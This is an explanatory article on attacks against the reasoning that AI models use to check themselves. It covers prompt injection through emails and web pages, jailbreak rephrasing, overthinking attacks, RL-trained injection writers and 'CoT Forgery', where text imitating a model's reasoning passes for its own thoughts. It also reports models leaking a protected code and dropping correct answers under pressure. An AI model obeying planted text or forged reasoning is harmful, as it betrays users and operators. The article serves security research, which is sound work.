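# Can attackers steer the reasoning a model uses to check itself?

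## What does it mean for a model to check itself, and where can an attacker get in?

A large language model is a program that continues text by producing tokens, units the size of a word or a piece of a word. It produces them one at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before its final answer. Besides new work on the problem, this reasoning includes passages, called self-checks, in which the model goes back over its work, the request or the documents it was given and tests them. Developers rely on self-checks for safer behaviour as well as better answers, so an attacker who can steer them can interfere with a safety measure.

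### From input to reasoning to answer

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes the process in two stages. Let $x$ be the input: the operator's instructions, the user's message and any documents. In the reasoning stage the model writes a string of reasoning tokens $r$, computing each from the input and the reasoning so far:

$r_i = \mathrm{LM}(x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$

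In the response stage it writes the answer $y$, computing each token from the input, the whole of the reasoning and the answer so far:

$y_j = \mathrm{LM}(x, r, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$

The reasoning $r$ can help only because the model takes it as input when it writes the answer $y$. Otherwise, a subtotal from the tenth line would be unavailable when the model wrote the answer.

Longer reasoning can make a model much more accurate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two reasoning models that anyone can download, each with a low, medium and high reasoning setting. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the larger model solved 50.4% of the problems on the low setting and 92.5% on the high one. The high setting uses more inference-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, mostly because the model writes more reasoning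 tokens. The smaller model wrote over 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average.

Reading back also means that any text in the reasoning can change the answer, whoever put it there. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* used this for defence, by inserting guidance into the reasoning of open models. One test hid an unrelated, low-priority instruction inside a document. A 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 ignored that instruction in 34.8% of cases without the guidance and in 50.2% with it. Guidance worked better at the beginning of the reasoning than at the end or at turning points such as "wait". Measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, suggest a reason. While reasoning, the models attended mostly to their own reasoning and much less to the input. An attacker's sentence in the same position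 would presumably have a similar effect.

### Three self-checks

The most familiar self-check tests whether the model's answer is right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a sentence in a chain of thought as such a check only if it is meant to establish whether an earlier result, assumption or conclusion is correct. Recomputing a product counts, but computing it for the first time or merely remarking about thinking again does not.

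This answer check is fairly weak even when nobody is attacking it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), lists verification and backtracking among the behaviors that let a model benefit from reasoning training. It also reports research in which reflection while answering rarely changed the first answer. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that advanced reasoning models can produce good solutions but often struggle to judge them without a known right answer for comparison.

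To answer "Does this request break my rules?", a model compares the request with its specification, the rules it is meant to apply, which may come in the prompt or from training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about such rules before answering. This check takes some judgement, because some rules are absolute and others are defaults. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, no user can lift the hard boundary against helping with a bomb, but a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, since the policy against abuse is only a default. Because the model has to work out which kind of rule applies, an attacker can try to sway it with arguments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, instructs the model not to let lower-authority text influence how it interprets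 higher-authority rules, however moral or logical the argument sounds.

The answer to "Who is giving this instruction?" depends on roles, the labels chat systems attach to each stretch of text to mark its source: system, developer, user, tool output, or the model itself. Developers intend these roles to carry different authority. The Model Spec ranks root rules first, which nobody in the conversation can override, then system, developer and user messages, and finally defaults, which context alone can displace. Tool outputs, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. The gpt-oss models use a slightly different order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should act, ranks Anthropic first, then the operators who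 build products on Claude, then users, though the ranking is not strict. Documents, search results and tool outputs fall outside this ranking, and Claude should treat any instructions they contain as information.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) treats this source check as a separate reasoning task that the model should finish before starting the user's task. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide it into three stages. The model must identify the relevant instructions and their sources, resolve any conflict by rank, and then write a response that follows the resolution. Each stage can fail independently. In one of their tests, the system instructions contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked the model to rewrite those instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its chain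 of thought that the code must not appear, but then printed it in the response.

### One stream of text

A self-check lacks two protections that an outside auditor has: working papers the client cannot write in, and accounting standards that come from somewhere other than the client's files. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out that system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens, separated only by role tags. The rules, evidence, working notes and verdict are therefore in the same sequence, and every token of the check can depend on every token of the material being checked.

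Official rankings give the assistant's own text, including its reasoning, little authority or none. But a chain of thought is useful only if the model acts on its conclusions, and Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning tag as a signal to do so. If a model mistook an outsider's text for its own reasoning, a failure known as role confusion, it would trust the outsider more than the user.

Separating the check from the task helps. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT a system instruction to answer only in English, then a later request for French. With one harmless exchange between the two, the model obeyed the system instruction 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. When they asked the same model, as a separate question, whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered correctly almost every time. The model could recognise the conflict but often failed to apply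 the rule during the task. They therefore built monitors in which the model makes a separate pass over the conversation or its own draft, though this pass still has to read what the attacker wrote. On GPT-5.3, the monitors cut violations by up to 86% against fixed attacks, but by 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence.

### The ways in

The user's message is the most direct entry point. The attacker needs only an account, chooses every word, sees the reply and can try again immediately. But system and developer rules take priority over the user's instructions.

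An attacker with no access to the model can still get in through material it retrieves, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The attacker needs to control part of something the model will read while working for someone else. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, using a public competition in which contestants controlled a fixed portion of one outside source. Contestants could also see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Because a real attacker would usually know less, Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack.

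Role labels record the channel through which text arrived, but the text may have been written by someone else. In a Model Spec example, a user pastes in an article on productivity for the assistant to summarise. The article ends with a request, which the user apparently hasn't noticed, to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The whole message, including that request, carries the user's label. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask the user about the request.

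Placing text at the start of the model's reasoning requires the most access. The attacker must either run the model, which anyone can do if its weights are downloadable, or use an interface that accepts text as if the model had written it. OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, but this is different from writing in its hidden chain of thought, which developers may not even see. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model, so inserting an opening line into its reasoning is only the easiest of several options. Attackers without this control can only send text that resembles reasoning, through the user's message or a retrieved page.

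Jailbreaks and prompt injections, which people often confuse, also differ in their entry point. A jailbreak is an input from the user meant to make a model do what its rules forbid. A prompt injection is text in material the model reads, written to take over its behaviour, and its victim is usually the user. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two by rank, describing a jailbreak as an attempt to override the system's instructions with a user's, and a prompt injection as an attempt to override the user's instructions with a tool's output. The vocabulary is not settled, and Ye and colleagues also count jailbreaks in which a user imitates a more trusted role as prompt injection.

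Attackers can also differ in their goals. Most want the model to give a wrong or forbidden answer, or to take an action the user never asked for. Others want to make the model slower and more expensive to use. In an overthinking attack, planted text makes a model reason far more than its task needs, though its answer may still be correct. The two goals can overlap, since Hu and colleagues list overthinking among the failures that make a model's performance worse.

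### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten of the 13 models had their thinking switched off, so the figures are weak evidence about self-checks, but they show how often a large group of determined attackers succeeds.

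A rate of 0.5% sounds safe until one asks how often the attacker can try. If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$1 - (1 - p)^K$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the case of a 1% rate, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The same formula, applied to the competition's lowest and highest rates, gives:

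| Rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are harder than others and attackers learn from their failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition on older models, whose results give an idea of how much attackers gain by selecting their attacks. With a curated set of attacks, a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced violations for nearly all of them on most models.

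Published success rates are also hard to compare because studies count success differently. Many count a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds, so the reported rate partly reflects the number of attempts. How success is judged matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without stock refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. Most of the replies they reviewed from one of the models only translated the request back into English.

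### An email addressed to the assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to sort the morning's email into "today" and "later". One message, a newsletter from a stationery shop, contains a request near the bottom for any AI system reading it to put the newsletter under "today". At worst, the newsletter ends up in the wrong folder. A similar attack in the competition had higher stakes. It used a fake marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

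Askell and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case. The assistant should not obey instructions in an email that a user shares, but it may take into account that the email contains them. A newsletter with text meant to influence its own placement probably belongs under "later". The shop's text can affect the self-check at seven points before the assistant makes that decision.

1. The application assembles the input. If it labels the newsletter as tool output, the source check has something to go on. If the user pasted the newsletter into the request, the label says "user" and the model has to find the boundary from the wording alone.

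2. The reasoning has to register the sentence as an attempted instruction and attribute it to the shop. Context complicates this. Kariyappa and Suh note that an email with a question in it is plain data when the user wants a summary, and carries an implied instruction when the user wants a reply.

3. The reasoning has to settle whose wish prevails. A sentence that the model took for the user's words, or for its own earlier conclusion, would arrive with a rank it does not have.

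4. The reasoning has to decide what "today" means. The newsletter could leave the task alone and supply a definition, for instance that any offer ending this week counts as urgent. This is a criteria attack, and a source check that looks only for commands may find nothing to reject.

5. The reasoning may test its provisional choice. For that it goes back to the newsletter, where the claim of urgency is still sitting, and can mistake the claim for evidence.

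6. The reasoning has to stop somewhere. A long puzzle in the newsletter could draw thousands of tokens out of the model before it files the message correctly, while a line declaring the matter settled could end the check too soon.

7. The model has to write the label. As with the access code that appeared in the pseudocode, the chain of thought can conclude "later" and the output can still read "today", and anyone who looked only at the reasoning would believe the check had worked.

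## Does more thinking make a model harder to fool?

There is good reason to expect more thinking to help, because a model that answers at once has to recognise a trick before its first word, while a reasoning model can first decode a disguised request and recall the relevant rule. OpenAI built the safety training of its first reasoning models on this idea, and in January 2025 some of its researchers reported that longer reasoning alone made many attacks fail. Later work has supported part of that finding but narrowed it considerably. Longer reasoning mostly helps a model apply a clear rule to an input it has read correctly, and attackers can often create cases where the rule is unclear or the model misreads the input.

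### Teaching a model to consult its rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method used to train its o-series models, starting with o1. OpenAI attributed earlier models' safety failures to their having to respond instantly, without time to work through borderline cases, and to their never having been shown the safety rules. In older methods, developers used the written rules only to label example answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from those labels.

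Deliberative alignment puts the text of the rules into the training itself, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data at all.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related requests, each with the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt, and collects the chains of thought and answers. Another model, which can see the policies, filters them. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts.
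3. It trains the model from the first step to imitate these examples.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the policy-aware model scores the answers.

The deletion in the second step matters most. In the resulting examples, the chain of thought cites rules that aren't in the input, so a model can learn to produce such reasoning only by memorising the rules. The method also doesn't need people to write or label the examples.

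In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies it as an attempt to trick the model, goes through the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. The second result matters because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing everything.

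The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from thinking, because o1 was also trained differently from the other models. The attacks were also somewhat out of date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed these jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment, and expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought. Mowshowitz still thought the method would work well against existing jailbreaks, most of which a model could catch by checking whether the text looked like a jailbreak.

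### Varying the effort on both sides

To measure what thinking contributes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only how long it reasons. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The standard defence at the time was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. It works best against attacks the developers anticipated, so attackers find new ones. Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for their tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks. They increased both the model's reasoning effort and the attacker's effort, and recorded how often the attack succeeded at each combination.

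The simplest tests were arithmetic problems. The model had to add or multiply two small numbers, or solve a harder problem from a mathematics benchmark. Its instructions told it to ignore everything inside a marked span, which was the only place the attacker could write. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. These goals are harmless, but each problem has one correct answer and one rule, so it is clear whether the attack worked.

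One attack filled the span with worked examples of the wrong behaviour, relying on language models' tendency to continue a pattern. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against a second attacker, a language model that could make up to 25 attempts and received a description of each failure.

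A small amount of reasoning can leave a model easier to fool than almost none. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the attack failed at the lowest effort, succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, and then less often as reasoning increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had too little computation at the lowest effort to do what the attacker wanted.

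Their most powerful attack inserted "soft tokens" instead of words. These are numerical vectors, here optimised to produce the wrong answer, and an ordinary customer could not submit them because the attack required full access to the model. Longer reasoning also helped against this attack in nearly all the tasks, but with enough unrestricted vectors the attack soon succeeded almost every time. In one successful case, the chain of thought contained a correct solution to an algebra problem, a statement that the model should ignore the marked text, and the right answer, 259, but then ended with 42. More checking would not have helped in that case, because the model had already found the right answer.

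The web tests were closer to real use. Zaremba and colleagues gave the models a question that is hard to answer from memory and a web page that contained both the answer and a planted instruction to output a particular word instead. Longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model read a series of pages with the planted instruction in the last one, and the success rate also fell close to zero once the model did enough reasoning. Repeating the instruction up to 256 times made little difference there.

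Forty red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five effort levels in random order, and the red-teamers didn't know which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts for each level, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried those prompts on the other four.

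| Measure | Lowest effort | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest and the highest took the most work to break, but the levels in between hardly differ on the first measure. On the second, each percentage is based on 80 prompts, so the top three levels are only about one prompt apart. The design may also exaggerate the gap between the lowest and highest levels, because the lowest was tested only on prompts that had already broken a higher level, and the highest only on prompts that had broken a lower one.

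Doubling the average number of attempts an attacker needs is useful, but it still leaves a success rate far above the near-zero rates in the arithmetic tests. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average of 11.0 attempts would mean a success rate of about 9% per attempt, and 22.6 attempts would mean about 4.4%. At the lower rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

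### Clear rules and rules with loopholes

In one group of tests, longer reasoning did not help. Zaremba and colleagues gave their attacking model a request for help with some misdeed and let it write any message that might draw out relevant information from the target model. The attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed, however much the target reasoned.

The attacker usually removed the sign of bad intent early on. Many facts have both good and bad uses, so a request for them may be acceptable once it no longer states a bad purpose. A related test rephrased the requests in the past tense, so a question about how to plagiarise without getting caught became one about how people had done so in earlier years. After the rephrasing, the success rate of the attack with worked examples rose from under 5% to as much as 25%. In the plagiarism case, the model described some common methods and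 explained that understanding them helps institutions detect them. The automatic grader counted this as a failure, but Zaremba and colleagues found nothing illegal in the response.

The arithmetic tests are different because all sound reasoning leads to the same result. The planted text is inside the marked span, the rule is to ignore it, and the sum has one answer. If the model starts to go wrong, more reasoning gives it more chances to notice. With an ambiguous rule, a model can reason correctly and still conclude that it should answer the question. More time may only make it more confident in that conclusion. Zaremba and colleagues compare the specification to a body of law and the model to a judge. Their experiments test whether judges do better with more time, but even a careful judge will let someone off if the law has a loophole.

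This explanation is partly convincing, but the researchers classed the task as ambiguous only after examining the past-tense responses, which had at first suggested that extra reasoning was no defence. A sceptic could object that any task on which longer reasoning fails might be labelled ambiguous. Another of their tests makes this less likely. They combined 60 misuse requests that did violate OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses. Robustness rose almost steadily with reasoning effort. So longer reasoning can help against the same kind of request when the violation is real and the attacker can't reword it into something permitted. This distinction offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the harm itself, because the attacker may get useful information either way.

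Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate its input into parts, telling data from instructions and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. A specification exists that settles what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification, either from the prompt or from training.
4. The model can apply it to the case in front of it, including cases unlike those in its training.

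The researchers say that inference-time compute helps with the fourth condition and that their work does not address the other three. In the newsletter example, a model that mistook the shop's sentence for the user's words would fail the first condition. It could then reason at length and correctly about a request the user never made. Even the fourth condition assumes reasoning of a sensible length, and the researchers describe "think less" attacks that cut it short and "nerd sniping" attacks that waste it.

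### When the model cannot read the input

More thinking also helped only a little against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small pixel changes that cause image models to misname the object. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% at the highest effort shown. Ambiguity can't explain why so many still worked, because each photograph has a correct label.

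McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning can help a model resist an attack only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) holds that extra computation at answering time helps more when the components of the attacked input more closely resemble the model's training data. The models that gain most are those that were already fairly robust.

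One of their pictures, an altered photograph of an American coot (a black water bird), shows how this might work. LLaVA-v1.5, an open image model with no training against attacks, described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. McDonald and colleagues gave this description, without the picture, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to choose a label from a list. Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high effort. They then gave it a hardened model's description of the picture as a black bird that might be a duck. This time Claude chose "redshank", a different bird, at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. Extra reasoning could help only with the second description, because the first didn't mention a bird.

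The main tests compared three versions of LLaVA. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA had light adversarial training, only in the part of the model that encodes images. Delta2-LLaVA was trained on adversarial examples throughout its large-scale image pretraining and again when it learned to follow instructions about images. On four standard image tests under attack, the original averaged 1.0, FARE-LLaVA 20.1 and Delta2-LLaVA 61.5.

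McDonald and colleagues then showed each model a photograph that had hostile text added to it, and asked for a description. An attacking program with access to the model's internals adjusted the pixels step by step to make the model repeat the hostile text. The researchers ran the attack with and without a written rule telling the model not to let text in the image influence its answer. They measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the attacker's text. A higher number is therefore better for the defender. After 300 steps the results were:

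| Model | Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the rule | Attacker's loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Heavy | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The rule helped the most robust model a lot and made no real difference to the middle one, but the weakest model did worse with it. A written rule doesn't protect a model that can't follow instructions about the picture it is given.

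However, the rule had little effect unless the researchers started each answer for the model with a proper description of the photograph, so that it only had to avoid adding the hostile text. The figures also come from only two runs per condition. They are better evidence that robustness and rules can reinforce each other than that adding a rule will protect a hardened model in practice.

A second experiment increased the computation by repeating the rule in the prompt. When the attacker could change the pixels by a large amount, five repetitions raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original LLaVA. A smaller limit keeps the picture closer to the training data, so under RICH the less robust models should then benefit more. FARE-LLaVA did, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. But repeating a sentence is a very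 crude substitute for reasoning, and the benefit might come simply from the model attending more to a longer prompt.

The return to Attack-Bard is therefore more informative, because the models did have to think in words before answering. Among the hardened models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. The original LLaVA also improved, from 38.0% to 44.5%. McDonald and colleagues count this as no benefit because it misses their strict threshold for statistical significance, but it would pass the more common 5% threshold. Hardened and ordinary models thus differ less sharply than their yes-or-no verdicts suggest. Greater size did not make up for a lack of hardening, since the far larger but unhardened Llama-3.2-Vision-90B only went from 27.0% to 27.5%.

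The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens produced significant gains only after its image encoder had been hardened. When shown a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and identified the insect correctly. The ordinary model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and misidentified the insect.

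All of these experiments used images, so it's unclear how far RICH applies to text. Most prompt injections are ordinary sentences, which any language model has seen many of, so RICH would seem to predict that longer reasoning helps against them, as it did in Zaremba and colleagues' web tests. But understanding the words of an injection is easier than working out who wrote them and whether they carry any authority, and nothing in adversarial image training obviously corresponds to that harder task. McDonald and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues on open models, in which longer reasoning could add risk when attackers can read it or the model acts on its own.

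### Newer models and better attackers

The clearest support since then for the idea that more reasoning effort helps comes from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They took requests that models nearly always refuse when stated plainly and split each into fragments. They scattered the fragments through a long document and ended with a neutral question about it. To refuse, a model had to put the fragments together and then recognise the request they formed.

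For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe responses rose with effort:

| Length of added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Fu and colleagues also classified the failures of the smaller gpt-oss-20b at a length of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model assembled the request without recognising it as harmful in 72.7% of all cases. At high effort, this fell to 13.0%. Responses in which the model gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. More effort therefore seems to help mainly by making the model more likely to notice that a rule applies, which is close to Zaremba and colleagues' fourth condition. The result also fits the distinction between clear and ambiguous rules, since these requests were harmful by any reading. Even at the highest effort, 37% of the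 larger model's responses were unsafe in the longest documents.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested how well models resist social pressure. After a model had answered a factual question correctly, the researchers challenged it eight times, with doubts, insults, claims of expertise and suggested wrong answers. Eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model that answers without extended reasoning. The ninth, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9%, but averaged 86.3% during the challenges, against 91.3% for GPT-4o. The models were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The study does show that an attacker can prompt a model to recheck a correct answer and abandon it. Of the 1,347 failures the researchers classified, 338 were cases of self-doubt,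 in which a model dropped a correct answer after a challenge that expressed doubt or disagreement but gave no new information.

Better judgement can also become a weakness. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, studied a jailbreak that uses a model's ability to recognise harmful replies as a guide to producing one. Among 30 open models, those that were better at classifying content as harmful were also more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.80. Let $p$ be the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to the plain request, and let $J$ be how many times more often it flags harmful replies than harmless ones. If the attack makes the model produce a reply of the kind it would flag, the chance of success is

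$B = \dfrac{Jp}{Jp + (1 - p)}$

A model that gives a harmful reply only 1% of the time, but flags harmful replies 99 times as often as harmless ones, would then fall to the attack half the time. The formula depends on the model using its own judgement in this way, which weaker models may be unable to do for unrelated reasons. To test the causal link, Hoang and colleagues trained four models to judge worse. The attack's success rate dropped from 81.1% to 24.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, but fell by less than four percentage points in the other three. The correlation probably partly reflects general ability as well as safety judgement. The 30 models also ran without extended reasoning, so the study is more about how well a model judges than how long it reasons. Reasoning may matter even less against an attacker who can alter a model's internal signals directly. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust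 LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), two reasoning models did worse than 12 defended ones.

In the most direct update to the web-page results, *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it whenever the target carried out the planted task. Training directly against the strongest targets failed because the attacker never succeeded and so had no successes to learn from. They instead trained it against a weaker model first and moved up in stages. They then ran the finished attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort levels, on 560 test cases involving shopping, code repositories and everyday errands.

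| Reasoning effort | Success per attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort helped only slightly, and on the code-repository tasks the attacker's single-attempt success rate was a little higher at high effort than at low. Yin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might have erased this small advantage.

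The planted instructions in the 2025 web tests openly conflicted with the user's question, and a model that reasoned before acting could notice this. Yin and colleagues' attacker began with similar instructions, but against stronger targets it learned to keep the user's task and present its own as a required first step, so that obeying the injection seemed to serve the user. A model that reasons carefully about how to complete the task may then follow the attacker's step unless it first checks where that step came from.

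Differences between models were much larger than differences between effort levels. Within ten attempts, the same attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna, 45.0% against Terra and 7.3% against Sol. Sol's result makes it look somewhat more robust than it is, because Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train the attacker against it. Even so, moving from low to high effort on Terra lowered the ten-attempt rate by less than five percentage points.

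## Can outside text pass for the model's own thoughts?

To check where an instruction came from, a model has to tell its own earlier reasoning apart from everything else it has read. Role labels are meant to mark the difference, and outsiders normally can't forge them, because the provider's software adds them and breaks up any imitation that a user types. But Ye and colleagues argue that models identify who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. If so, an attacker could cause role confusion just by imitating a chain of thought. The stationery shop in the newsletter example could write something that resembled the assistant's own notes, with the decision already made, without having to command or persuade the assistant.

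A model can resist an injection in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. With role perception, the model recognises that the text came from a tool and treats it as data, whatever it says. With attack memorisation, it recognises a kind of request that its training taught it to refuse. Both produce good scores on a benchmark of known attacks, but memorisation is likely to fail when an attacker finds a new wording. Ye and colleagues measured what happens inside models to find out which one they rely on.

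### Reading the role from the model's internal state

Their instrument is the role probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal state which role label surrounds a token. In ordinary chats, labels and style go together: user text tends to ask questions, and reasoning text sounds like planning. A classifier trained on chats could therefore learn the style and ignore the label. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

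1. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They made five copies of every passage and labelled them as system text, user text, reasoning, assistant text and tool output. The words were the same in all five.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded the hidden state of each token, which is the list of numbers the model uses to represent that token at a given layer. They left out the label tokens themselves.
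4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.

For each role $r$, the classifier learns a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$. It then turns the hidden state $h_t$ of token $t$ into a probability for each role:

$P(r \mid h_t) = \dfrac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. A token's CoTness is the probability for the reasoning role, and its Userness and Toolness are the probabilities for the user and tool roles. Because the words are the same in every copy, the classifier can only learn what the label changes. Ye and colleagues also added random filler to some copies so that a token's position wouldn't reveal the label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) goes further by training its probes on conversations made of random tokens, which have no topic or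 style to learn.

Ye and colleagues first tried their probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. They scored the model's reasoning passages under three sets of labels:

| Labels on the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

With the correct labels, user text scored 3% and assistant text 5%, so the probe could pick out reasoning in a real conversation even though its training data contained no real conversations. The score for reasoning barely changed when the labels were removed, although they were the only thing the probe had learned to detect. Labelling the reasoning as user text didn't lower the score either, and the Userness of those passages was only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that labels and style affect the same internal feature,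 and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict.

One conversation is not much evidence, so a larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. This time, each whole conversation was inside tool labels, as happens when an agent reads a web page that contains a fake user command. The table gives the scores for the user-written text.

| Model | Userness with user labels | Userness with tool labels | Toolness with tool labels |
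|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed well above zero in the middle column, so labels alone don't determine whose text the model takes it to be. The effect was even stronger for assistant text, which still scored 85% to 98% under tool labels.

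However, the larger test includes no results for reasoning text. Ye and colleagues later added that a linear probe could separate user text from assistant text in every model they tried, but could separate reasoning text in fewer of them. They said it separated reasoning especially well in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the evidence that style can make text register as reasoning therefore comes from a model unusually well suited to showing this effect.

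A text's position can also override its label. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began at the 100th token scored about 5%.

### Forged reasoning in chats and agents

Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery to test whether this confusion matters in practice. The attacker adds a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. The passage is in a user message or a web page, unlike errors placed directly in the model's reasoning. They tried each attack once and did not revise those that failed.

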